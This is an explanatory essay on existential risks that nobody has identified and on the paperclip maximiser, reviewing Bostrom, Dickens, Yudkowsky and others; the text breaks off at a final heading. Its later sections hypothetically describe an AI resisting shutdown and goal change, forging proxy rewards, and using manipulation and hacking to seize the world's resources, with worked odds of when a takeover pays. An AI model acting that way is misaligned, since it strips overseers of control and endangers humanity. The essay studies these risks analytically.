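# Unidentified existential risks and the paperclip maximiser

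## What the claim and the example say

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Most lists of such risks include nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence. Some researchers add threats that nobody has thought of yet, and treat them as a reason to work on existential risk in general as well as on known dangers. The paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that destroys humanity in the course of making paperclips, often comes up in the same discussions. It has become the best-known illustration of a catastrophe that happens in a way the AI's makers did not foresee.

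### Existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they would affect and how badly. He reserved the term for the most widespread and severe, those that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war would not qualify, and neither would ten years of a Nazi-style empire, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A world government that permanently froze technology would qualify, even if nobody died.

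Probability in this literature means reasonable belief on present evidence. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe for anyone who can't tell whether a lion lives in it. Similarly, some of the builders of the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because the people running it had some reason for doubt at the time. Any probability for a threat that nobody has described has to be subjective in this way, because there is no mechanism to calculate from.

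Philosophers and economists use expected utility to compare actions whose outcomes are uncertain. They calculate an action's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products.

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

The sum gives very large numbers for extinction. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which comes to about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation. The calculation assumes that the value of lives simply adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Many moral philosophers reject at least one of these assumptions. For anyone who accepts them, even a small probability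 of "something else" is hard to ignore.

### Risks that nobody has described

Not knowing how big a risk is differs from not knowing what the risk is, though the two are easy to confuse. Nuclear war, for example, is easy to describe, but nobody can say with confidence how likely a large one would be to end civilisation for good.

The uncertainty can be large even where an expert analysis looks reassuring. Suppose a scientific study finds that some catastrophe X is extremely improbable. The study might contain a hidden mistake, so the full probability has two parts:

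P(X) = P(X | study sound) × P(study sound) + P(X | study flawed) × P(study flawed)

In a hypothetical example, a study's estimate of the chance of X is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the study is seriously flawed. If it is, the chance of X is one in a thousand. The total chance of X is then about one in a million, a thousand times the study's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Bostrom argues that this possibility often accounts for most of the estimated probability of improbable disasters, especially those involving new technology.

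Even so, the formula includes an X, which is missing when the risk is unidentified. In *Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (2023), the economist Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné defines "unknown unknowns" as relevant future contingencies that "lack an ex ante description", meaning a description before the event. He pictures existing knowledge as a table, with objects down the side, attributes along the top and a cross wherever an object has an attribute. A discovery may put a cross in a blank cell, or it may add a row or a column. The second case is harder because nobody can estimate the entries in a row they haven't thought to draw. Being unable to take a possibility into account because one hasn't conceived of it is called unawareness.

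Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing in 2002. *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains it as being ignorant of one's own ignorance. That is slightly too strong here, because someone who writes "something else" at the bottom of a list of dangers knows that the list may have a gap but can't say what belongs in it.

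Some existential risks may already be possible without anyone having noticed them. Ozone depletion is an example of an unnoticed risk, though on a smaller scale than extinction. Industry was releasing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) before anyone knew that these gases destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The Union of International Associations dates the discovery of the problem to 1974. In 1985, British scientists reported rapid springtime ozone loss over Antarctica. According to Times Higher Education's *Emission to kill*, this "came as a total surprise", because nobody had expected the greatest loss to occur there.

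Other unidentified risks will become possible only with technology that does not exist yet. Genetically engineered viruses were once a danger of this kind. Around 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice altered mousepox and ended up with a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but Bostrom reports a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Nobody in 1930 could have listed this danger, because nobody knew how to splice a gene into a virus, and thinking harder about the technology of the time would not have helped much.

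### Two early statements of the claim

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, published *The End of the World* in 1996. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review of the book in Times Higher Education, reproduces his list of threats. Leslie lists seven natural disasters and nine man-made ones among the risks that people often fail to recognise, and both groups end with "Something-we-know-not-what". He compared this unknown threat to the ozone hole, because it would be a nasty surprise caused by technological advance.

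Six years later Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, from sudden extinction to the gradual loss of everything people value, and included an entry for unforeseen risks in each. The fullest entry is in the section on sudden extinction, under the heading "Something unforeseen". He begins it with "We need a catch-all category", calls it foolish to be confident that people have already anticipated every significant risk, and warns that future discoveries may reveal "novel ways of destroying the world". A catch-all in this sense is the hypothesis "something not on our list", with some probability assigned to it.

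Bostrom did not estimate the probability of the catch-all category, "the unforeseen". He did list the eleven routes to sudden extinction roughly in order of probability, as a basis for discussion, and ranked the unforeseen seventh, below nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence but above natural disease and asteroid impact.

The broader the other entries on a list of risks, the less is left for the catch-all. Leslie's list also includes disaster from "some other branch of technology, perhaps just agricultural". A catastrophe from some future farming method would fall under that entry, even though nobody in 1996 could have said anything useful about it. So two people could agree about every possible disaster and still disagree about how many are unidentified.

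### The paperclip maximiser

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good only at chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is not integrated enough to count as a single intellect.

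A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone values filing for itself, but people do it because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with things they care about.

In the story, a well-meaning team of programmers builds the first superintelligence but makes a mistake in designing its goals, so that its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is far better than any human at planning and inventing technology, and it chooses whatever it expects to yield the most paperclips. It resists any attempt to change its goal. It converts the whole Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Although the machine hates nobody,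 humanity does not survive, because people could interfere with the plan and their bodies are made of usable matter.

The paperclip maximiser cannot itself be an example of an unidentified risk, because a threat is no longer unidentified once someone has described it, even if the programmers in the story did not foresee it. Bostrom applied the same rule in 2002, when he remarked that solar flares, supervolcanoes and other foreseen hazards were "hence not members of the current category". Superintelligence had its own entry, the fourth, on that list a year before the paperclip example appeared. Bostrom illustrated it with a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator.

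At most, the example can show what an unidentified threat could be like before anyone describes it. The people responsible mean no harm, the task looks trivial, and the danger lies in a consequence they never considered. Bostrom used some of his other examples this way. His 2002 list includes a few disasters that physics experiments might conceivably cause. He calls them "merely illustrations of the general case", which is that physicists keep discovering strange phenomena and one of those might be dangerous. An illustration may or may not also support the claim it illustrates.

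A superintelligence might pursue its goal by methods that humans haven't thought of, and Bostrom suggests that these could even involve undiscovered physics. It seems cleaner not to count such methods as a separate, unidentified risk, because "a superintelligence with the wrong goal destroys humanity" already describes the risk. Not knowing the method is part of the uncertainty about how large that risk is.

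### What kinds of evidence could bear on them

Nobody can collect statistics on human extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, points out that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent. All the available evidence is therefore indirect, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to the general claim and to the paperclip story.

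The historical record can help assess the claim by showing how often informed people failed to foresee a serious danger. It also suggests that natural hazards, including ones nobody has noticed, are unlikely to end humanity in the next hundred years, because humanity has already survived for hundreds of thousands. This reasoning does not offer the same reassurance about new technology. Bostrom points out that it has a weakness even for natural hazards, since people could only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived, however rare such planets are.

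Expert estimates show what people who have thought about the question believe, but they can be unstable. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, started from a 5 per cent risk of extinction within five centuries, based on the known dangers. He raised it to 40 per cent after considering the "doomsday argument", the idea that people alive today would be improbably early in human history if humanity were going to last for millions of years. In his book published the next month, as quoted by Times Higher Education, he put the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which implies a 30 per cent risk. Estimating the total risk by adding the probabilities of separate disasters is also error-prone, because any disaster missing from the list gets a probability of zero unless the list includes a catch-all.

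Experiments on human judgement can test whether people make that mistake, and how badly. Bostrom suspected a "good-story bias", in which people overrate the dangers that would make a good film. If he is right, people should be especially likely to underrate a danger with no plot. Such experiments could show whether estimates tend to be too high or too low, but not the correct figure for the catch-all.

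Evidence about the paperclip story can make a described risk look larger or smaller, but it cannot measure the catch-all. Some of this evidence comes from mathematical proofs. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, for instance, uses decision theory to work out what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random, to test whether very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. Such a proof can establish what follows from its assumptions, but not whether anyone will build a machine that satisfies them. Other evidence comes from tests on real AI systems. These can show whether a system trained on a proxy reward, a measurable signal used in place of what its designers want, learns to pursue the signal at the designers' expense, and whether it resists correction. The results apply to the systems tested, and extending them to a superintelligence requires a further argument.

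## The argument that the worst threats may be unidentified

Most people who study existential risk would agree that their lists of dangers may be incomplete. *The importance of unknown existential risks* (Dickens, 2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for the stronger claim that the danger most likely to cause an existential catastrophe may be missing from those lists.

### The trend in known risks

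Dickens reasons from the dangers that people already know about. In numbered steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have a very small chance of causing an existential catastrophe in any one century.
2. Dangers that people created in the twentieth century, such as nuclear war, have a larger chance.
3. Dangers from technology that researchers are still developing, such as engineered pandemics and superintelligent AI, have a larger chance still.
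4. People recognised these dangers in roughly that order, so the most recently recognised ones look the worst.
5. Technology will keep advancing and the pattern will continue, so worse dangers may be coming that nobody has thought of yet.

Step 1 comes closest to an observation, because humanity has a long record of surviving natural hazards. Steps 2 and 3 are judgements, and Dickens takes the ranking from estimates by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Step 4 adds a historical record, which fits the pattern better if one sorts the dangers by when they became possible rather than by when people noticed them. Scientists took asteroid impacts seriously as a cause of mass extinction only around 1980, for example, decades after the atomic bomb. Step 5 is an extrapolation from only three groups of risks. Dickens was no more than 50 per cent confident that the argument is correct.

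Sorting the dangers by when they became possible also narrows the conclusion. If danger grows because technology advances, the trend is a reason to worry about technologies that don't exist yet, but a much weaker reason to suspect an unnoticed danger today. Unnoticed present-day dangers might even be smaller than the known ones, since people could well notice the biggest dangers first. For present-day dangers, Dickens relies instead on the observation that scientists described nuclear winter only about forty years after the first atomic bomb.

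### Inventions as balls from an urn

A trend is more convincing if there is some reason for it to continue, and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) offers a possible reason. Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or technology. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody can put a ball back.

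His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could try to keep the method secret, but others would rediscover it. Governments could ban glass, but old panes would remain for years. A few hundred people who wanted to destroy a city would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and among billions there would probably be that many, motivated by hatred, ransom or curiosity.

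This technology is fatal only to a society in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States in that condition can't monitor people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, particularly where national security is at stake. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society has moved far enough out of this condition.

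"Devastation" here has a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. Bostrom sets it at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever threatens extinction. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but does not use it for most of the paper.

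A black ball could make destruction easy for individuals, but it could also reward whichever country attacks first, or tempt billions of people into small actions that add up to a disaster. The type closest to an unidentified risk is a technology with a hidden flaw, which well-meaning and well-coordinated people would decide to use because they had miscalculated the danger. One example would be a particle physics experiment that unexpectedly converted the planet into another form of matter, though physicists who have analysed this possibility put the chance at practically nothing.

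Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The urn metaphor makes it easy to imagine how a civilisation could do well for thousands of years and then ruin itself with one discovery, but it is not evidence that such a discovery is possible.

### The arithmetic of repeated draws

Suppose every invention has the same chance p of being a black ball, whatever came before it. The chance that n inventions in a row are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one black ball is

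P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per invention (p) | After 100 inventions | After 1,000 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

In the middle row, the risk from any one invention looks negligible, but after a thousand inventions a black ball is more likely than not. All three values of p are made up, though, and so is the unit, because there is no agreed way to count inventions. If p stays constant and above zero, a black ball becomes almost certain in the long run, but that could take a century or longer than the Earth will last.

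The absence of a black ball so far only modestly narrows the plausible range for p, the chance that a given invention is one. Even if p were 3 in 1,000, a civilisation would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through its first thousand inventions unharmed. Early inventions were also probably safer than later ones, so the safety of pottery, for example, is poor evidence about the safety of gene editing.

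The draws also don't have to be independent. Bostrom suggests imagining strings between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags out others. Suppose inventions come in tied groups of ten, and each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being all black and is otherwise all safe. Each invention still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black, but a thousand inventions are now only a hundred separate draws, so the chance of disaster falls from 63 per cent to 10 per cent.

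How dangerous a discovery is can also depend on what was discovered before it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) calls simple, inexpensive instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity "recipes for ruin". He points out that whether something is such a recipe depends on its surroundings. A pathogen may be deadly to one population but harmless to another with some immunity, and a missile is less dangerous if an effective shield already exists. In terms of the urn, a ball's colour can depend on which balls have already been drawn. Nielsen allows for exceptions where no defence would help, such as an inexpensive way to create a large black hole on Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible.

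People might also get some warning. Bostrom imagines balls whose texture hints at their colour, so that inventors could leave the suspicious ones for later. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could do this thoroughly, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to "separate the lions from the lambs". If he was right, the clues will be weakest for discoveries whose uses nobody has worked out yet, and those discoveries are the most likely source of an unidentified danger.

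### Torres's case that totals are too low

The urn covers only dangers that people create. Phil Torres's 2015 IEET essay on underestimating annihilation includes unimagined technologies and the unintended effects of familiar ones, but also natural phenomena that are too rare for anyone to have observed or that only a future theory of physics could predict.

Known disasters could also combine in ways that nobody has studied. Torres imagines a loss of biodiversity that kills one billion people and a regional nuclear war that kills two billion. If they happened together, the war might push a weakened ecosystem into collapse, and the death toll could be six billion instead of three. Someone who estimated the two disasters separately would miss the extra three billion deaths. The example is a fair criticism of lists that treat each risk in isolation, though a combination of known disasters is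 only partly unidentified.

The essay's most ambitious argument is that some dangers may be beyond human understanding, as a combustion engine is beyond a dog's. Torres concludes that everyone should raise their estimate of the chance of annihilation, whatever it currently is. As it stands, this advice can't be right, because anyone who followed it would have a new estimate to which the same advice would apply, and so on up to certainty. It makes sense for someone who has only added up the named dangers, but someone who has already made an allowance for unidentified ones needs a reason to think that allowance is too small. Human limitations aren't such a reason, because the facts that people can't grasp might include reassuring ones.

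### Whether the known categories already cover everything

Broad categories in a list of known risks leave fewer risks outside it, so perhaps very little is left to discover. Dickens replies that people kept discovering new existential risks throughout the past century. He also tried to list every possibility, but gave up after about a dozen entries, such as a worldwide loss of the motivation to have children. Such entries were too vague to show where the danger would come from or how likely it was, and a properly detailed list would probably have been too long to manage.

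Bostrom's scheme has a similar limitation. Its categories of overly easy destruction, bad incentives and hidden flaws cover many of the ways a technology could devastate civilisation, but a biologist who reads the paper still won't know which experiment to avoid. The objection therefore works only if a danger counts as "identified" once it falls under a heading, and identifying a danger in that sense does little to help anyone prevent it.

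### Whether new risks only look large

The trend may also be an illusion due to ignorance. In *80,000 Hours' Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview that Dickens quotes, Ord says that an asteroid impact can sound like a very plausible way for humanity to end. Humanity's long survival lowers the estimated risk, but no comparable evidence corrects the first guess about a new technology.

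A first guess of this kind is a prior, an estimate made before the relevant evidence comes in. Suppose researchers know so little about a new danger that its true chance per century could be anywhere from one in a million to one in ten, with every tenfold step equally likely. The average over that range is about 0.9 per cent, because the few high values dominate it, but the true value is below 0.9 per cent in almost four cases out of five. If every danger starts out this way, the newest ones will all be estimated at 0.9 per cent, while the estimates for most of the older ones will have fallen well below that as evidence accumulated. The newest dangers would therefore look worst even if technology were not becoming more dangerous, an effect that resembles regression to the mean.

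This seriously weakens the step from "recent risks look worst" to "future risks will be worse", but it does less to show that unidentified risks are small. In the example, first guesses are too high most of the time but correct on average, because the occasional danger that turns out to be one in ten makes up for the many that turn out to be negligible. Showing that unidentified risks are small would require evidence that first guesses are too high on average. The wartime fear of igniting the atmosphere is one case of a first guess that was too high, but a handful of cases can't settle whether the average is too high.

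Dickens is not persuaded by the objection, because he thinks most of human history is a poor guide to a civilisation more technologically advanced and closely connected than any before it. He also points to occasions when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war. Those near misses support a substantial estimate of the risk from nuclear war, but they don't help much in estimating the risks from engineered pandemics or AI, which the trend relies on most. Several decades of advanced biotechnology and AI without a catastrophe would be good evidence that first guesses had been too high, but nobody has that evidence yet.

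### Whether AI makes the rest unimportant

The objection Dickens takes most seriously is that AI matters more than any undiscovered risk. Humans control the planet largely because they are more intelligent than other animals, and a superintelligence could take that control away. A new weapon or disease would not change who is in charge in the same way. A friendly superintelligence, on the other hand, might protect humanity from everything else, and then unidentified risks would hardly matter.

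The unidentified risks can be ignored only if one of those outcomes is close to certain. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity and a 40 per cent chance that it makes humanity permanently safe. That leaves a 50 per cent chance that it does neither, so the other risks keep half their weight. They keep their full weight for the years before a superintelligence exists.

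MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. In the middle row of the table above, a thousand inventions would carry the same 63 per cent risk whether they took a hundred years or ten, but people would have a tenth of the time to respond to each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the challenges they expect from such a period, but call the list incomplete because it leaves out technologies that nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them". They accept that an aligned superintelligence, one that does what people intend, could solve some of the problems, but it could not solve those that arrive before it exists.

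Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it would confer power and make dangerous technologies easier to develop, whether or not it escapes human control. On this view, AI is one of the main reasons to expect unidentified risks, so it makes little sense to weigh the two against each other.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that the greater the risk from biotechnology, the less risk superintelligence can add, because someone might use biotechnology to destroy civilisation before superintelligence is developed. Biotechnology is a known threat, but the same reasoning applies to any danger, identified or not, that might arrive first.

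### Whether protection will arrive in time

If unidentified dangers come mainly from future technology, people will have time to prepare. Dickens reports that this was Ord's main reason for not giving unforeseen risks a higher estimate. There is some economic support for this argument. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, societies tend to invest more in safety as they get richer. This is expected in theory, because most people are risk-averse enough to give up a larger share of their wealth to avoid a catastrophic loss as they get richer.

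Bostrom is less confident, mainly because of timing. International agreements can take decades, and a dangerous discovery could spread within days of publication. Protection might even be needed before everyone sees the danger, for instance if governments can't explain the threat without teaching people how to carry it out. He adds that during the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them and still managed only limited disarmament.

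Relying on future protection is also somewhat circular because, as Dickens notes, that protection may exist only because people today took unidentified risks seriously. The objection justifies a lower estimate of the danger if the protection will come anyway, from governments or general prosperity, but it is a bad reason to stop working on the protection.

### Existence without a magnitude

Denying that unidentified existential risks exist means believing that today's lists are complete, even for technologies that nobody has invented. That is hard to believe, and none of the objections requires it. The existence of such risks is a weak conclusion, though, because a single danger with a one in a trillion chance would be enough to establish it. The trend was supposed to show that some unidentified risks are large, but it depends on estimates that may be high only because the dangers are new.

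Nielsen thinks that people will probably discover a recipe for ruin one day if science continues under present institutions. He doesn't argue for this in detail, because doing so would mean conveying an entire culture. He suspects that much of the disagreement about existential risk arises because physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much potential lies hidden in the physical world, while many economists do not. If he is right, the two sides choose different values of p because of their training, and the urn model can't be used to determine which choice is better.

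People can put odds on some undiscovered things. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) mentions a bet with a fellow physicist, Renato Renner, about whether physics will go beyond the standard quantum theory of measurement by 2040. Renner staked 100 cases of wine against Kent's one. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Kent if he thinks the chance is above about 1 per cent, and for Renner if he thinks it is below. They could agree on terms because they can say what would count as winning, which nobody can do for an unidentified risk. A bet on extinction also could not be paid out if extinction happened.

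## The paperclip thought experiment, step by step

Unlike an unidentified risk, the paperclip maximiser has a description, so we can work out which parts of the story the catastrophe depends on.

### Two uses in one paper

Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions paperclips twice. The first mention is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions, under the point that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence might serve humanity with no wish to free itself, or it might care only about something arbitrary, such as paperclips. The example just shows how wide the range of possible goals is, and doesn't yet involve a mistake or a disaster.

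Bostrom returns to paperclips later in the paper, as the result of a well-meaning team's "big mistake in designing its goal system". He also describes two other failures. Developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves, or it might create a "false utopia" that looks desirable today but has lost something essential to human flourishing. He doesn't explain the paperclip team's mistake. It could have been a careless instruction or a technical fault, and later versions of the story differ on this.

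### Later versions and a disputed origin

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes the AI a factory manager. Someone deliberately gives it the paperclip goal, and the story ends as before. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on the book, lists this as an example of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI diverts most resources into infrastructure for its goal.

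Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dislikes the factory version. He explained why to the podcaster Sam Harris in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (MIRI, 2018). He said the example began as a reply to someone who thought humans shouldn't restrain minds smarter than their own, because such minds would create something worthwhile. Yudkowsky worried that an AI would instead end up with more or less random values, and that the thing it valued most would happen to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. Paperclips stood for anything that is worthless even to someone very open-minded about what has value. He added that nobody at Google would be foolish enough to build an AI and tell it to make paperclips.

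It isn't clear who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky told Harris "As far as I know, it's me", but allowed that it could be Bostrom. An older wiki article on the forum LessWrong, *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom's 2003 paper. Revisions on the Alignment Forum show that editors later changed the credit to conversations between the two men, and then to Yudkowsky alone. The earliest confirmed mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer but must have written it some time before, so the dates don't show who was first. Yudkowsky remembers an earlier message about paperclip-shaped molecules, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

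### A bad instruction or an accidental goal

The factory version and Yudkowsky's version go wrong at different points. The factory's owners choose a bad goal and the AI adopts it faithfully, which AI researchers call an outer alignment failure. In Yudkowsky's version, people choose some other goal, but the AI's internal processes produce one that nobody asked for. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the current form of the wiki article, calls this an inner alignment failure and presents it as the lesson Yudkowsky says he intended.

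Engineers who want an AI to keep customers happy might train it with customer ratings as the proxy reward. If the AI comes to care about ratings and starts forging them, the engineers chose the wrong signal. But the ratings might be perfectly accurate, and a green light might happen to come on in the laboratory whenever a customer is happy. An AI that came to care about green lights would behave well throughout its training, and might then fill the world with green lights if given the chance. A better signal would prevent the AI from forging ratings, but not from coming to care about green lights.

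"Nobody would ask for paperclips" is therefore a good answer to the factory version, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's, in which the goal arises by accident. The factory version stipulates that the AI wants paperclips without limit. An accidental goal could instead be modest, muddled or confined to certain situations, so Yudkowsky also needs a reason to expect an open-ended one.

The accidental version is also closer to an unidentified risk because the designers can't list in advance the goals that might emerge, although the general danger of a wrong goal is known.

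### The assumptions

Either version ends in catastrophe only if five assumptions hold:

1. The AI is a capable planner. It predicts the results of its possible actions and picks whichever yields the most paperclips. A machine that only repeated what it had learned might flood a warehouse with paperclips, but it would not invent a way to take over the Earth.
2. It has one open-ended goal, so more paperclips are always better and nothing else matters. With a limited goal it might stop, and if it also cared about people it would have to weigh their welfare against paperclips.
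3. Its intelligence does not correct its goal. The orthogonality thesis supports this assumption, because it holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. If the thesis is false, a clever enough machine might give up paperclips of its own accord.
4. Wanting paperclips leads it to want survival, an unchanged goal and more resources. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share instrumental ones. Without it, the AI might let people switch it off or reprogram it, and might use only the wire in its own factory.
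5. It has enough power to succeed. A weaker AI would lose a fight with humanity, or would foresee losing and go on making paperclips peacefully.

The reasoning behind instrumental convergence is informal. More resources let the machine make more paperclips. It can't make any while switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death. Yudkowsky quotes a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." Gallow and others have tested the reasoning with proofs.

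The paperclip maximiser takes over only because people are in the way of making paperclips, not because it wants to rule. *Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. His complaint is fair for stories about robots that want to rule, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser.

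An agent that wants X will avoid becoming one that wants Y if the change would make X less likely. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom presents this as reassuring, because a superintelligence that starts out friendly would choose to stay friendly. He limits the argument to machines with a definite top goal. Humans have many competing drives and may have no top goal, so the argument may not apply to them, or to an AI whose goals were similarly conflicting.

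The assumption about power involves several abilities. *Superintelligence 8*, an earlier post from the same reading group, lists six that would help an AI take control: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. An AI with only some of these might use them to acquire the rest.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) argues against the idea that an AI could get this far by rewriting itself. In his view, the AI would have to modify itself to get rapidly better at predicting its surroundings, and he uses a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that such improvement has important limits. If he is right, a sudden leap to superintelligence is much less plausible. However, an AI could also become powerful because people build a very capable one or let it run much of the economy. Yudkowsky told Harris that self-improvement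 seemed less necessary than it had ten years earlier, since the game-playing program AlphaZero had become superhuman without redesigning itself in any deep way.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the goal being open-ended. The AI can choose between a safe plan that is certain to produce 1 million (10⁶) paperclips and a takeover plan that has a 1 per cent chance of producing 10²⁰ and otherwise produces none. The larger figure is not extravagant, since at a gram each, 10²⁰ paperclips would use less than a ten-millionth of the Earth's mass.

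The expected number of paperclips from the takeover is 0.01 × 10²⁰ = 10¹⁸, a trillion times as many as from the safe plan. The AI would therefore attempt the takeover despite a 99% chance of failure. The takeover has the higher expected number at any chance of success above 10⁶ ÷ 10²⁰, or one in a hundred trillion.

This recklessness comes from valuing every paperclip equally, however many already exist. Suppose instead that the AI's satisfaction rises by one point each time the number of paperclips grows tenfold. The safe plan then scores 6 points. A successful takeover scores 20, but a 1 per cent chance of 20 is worth 0.2, so the AI chooses the safe plan. It would switch to the takeover once the chance of success passed 30 per cent (6 ÷ 20). *Superintelligence 12* mentions such risk-averse preferences as a possible way to avoid the problem. They would restrain a weak AI, but a superintelligence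 that was nearly certain to succeed would still attempt the takeover.

Another approach is to cap the goal at 1 million paperclips, so that any beyond the first million count for nothing:

| Plan | Expected value, no cap | Expected value, capped at 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Takeover with a 1% chance | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ |

With the cap, the safe plan is a hundred times better than the takeover. Even a takeover that was certain to succeed would only be equally good.

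### Whether a capped goal would be safe

Bostrom replies that an AI with a capped goal might still not stop. An agent that reasons by probability can never be completely certain that it has made a million paperclips, since it might have miscounted. It could make extra ones in case it had. If the goal is exactly a million, it could build ever better computers and instruments to check the count. Either way, its use of resources has no obvious end.

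The example can test this reply too. Suppose the goal is worth 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and that the AI has finished the safe plan and is 99.9999 per cent sure of its count. Stopping now is worth 0.999999. Alternatively, it could seize the planet's resources and remove all doubt. Call the chance that this works q, and suppose that if it fails, angry humans melt the paperclips down:

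Value of taking over = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

Taking over is better only if q is greater than 0.999999, so an AI should stop whether its chance of success is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. Bostrom's reply works for a superintelligence that is practically certain to win, or for one whose paperclips would be safe even if the attempt failed. In the second case, even a tiny chance of removing doubt is worth taking.

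The reply also holds only if the drastic plan offers something that a modest one does not. The AI could recount the paperclips instead. Each recount would reduce its doubt, so a takeover would have to be safer to be worth the risk. But the doubt would never reach zero, so the AI would always have a small reason to take over if it could do so without risk.

That small reason is easy to outweigh. In the example, removing all doubt gains the AI one millionth of the goal's value, so a penalty of one hundred-thousandth of that value for taking over would be enough to stop it. Designers could also have the AI stop once it is 99 per cent sure, or limit its goal to the next hour. Such terms are hard to write without loopholes, since "taking over" is much harder to define than "paperclip".

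One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world". He argued that an AI that couldn't understand those words couldn't understand "make 10 paperclips" either. He has a point about understanding, but the AI must also adopt the whole request as its goal, which it fails to do in Yudkowsky's version of the story.

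### Whether an intelligent machine would see that the goal is silly

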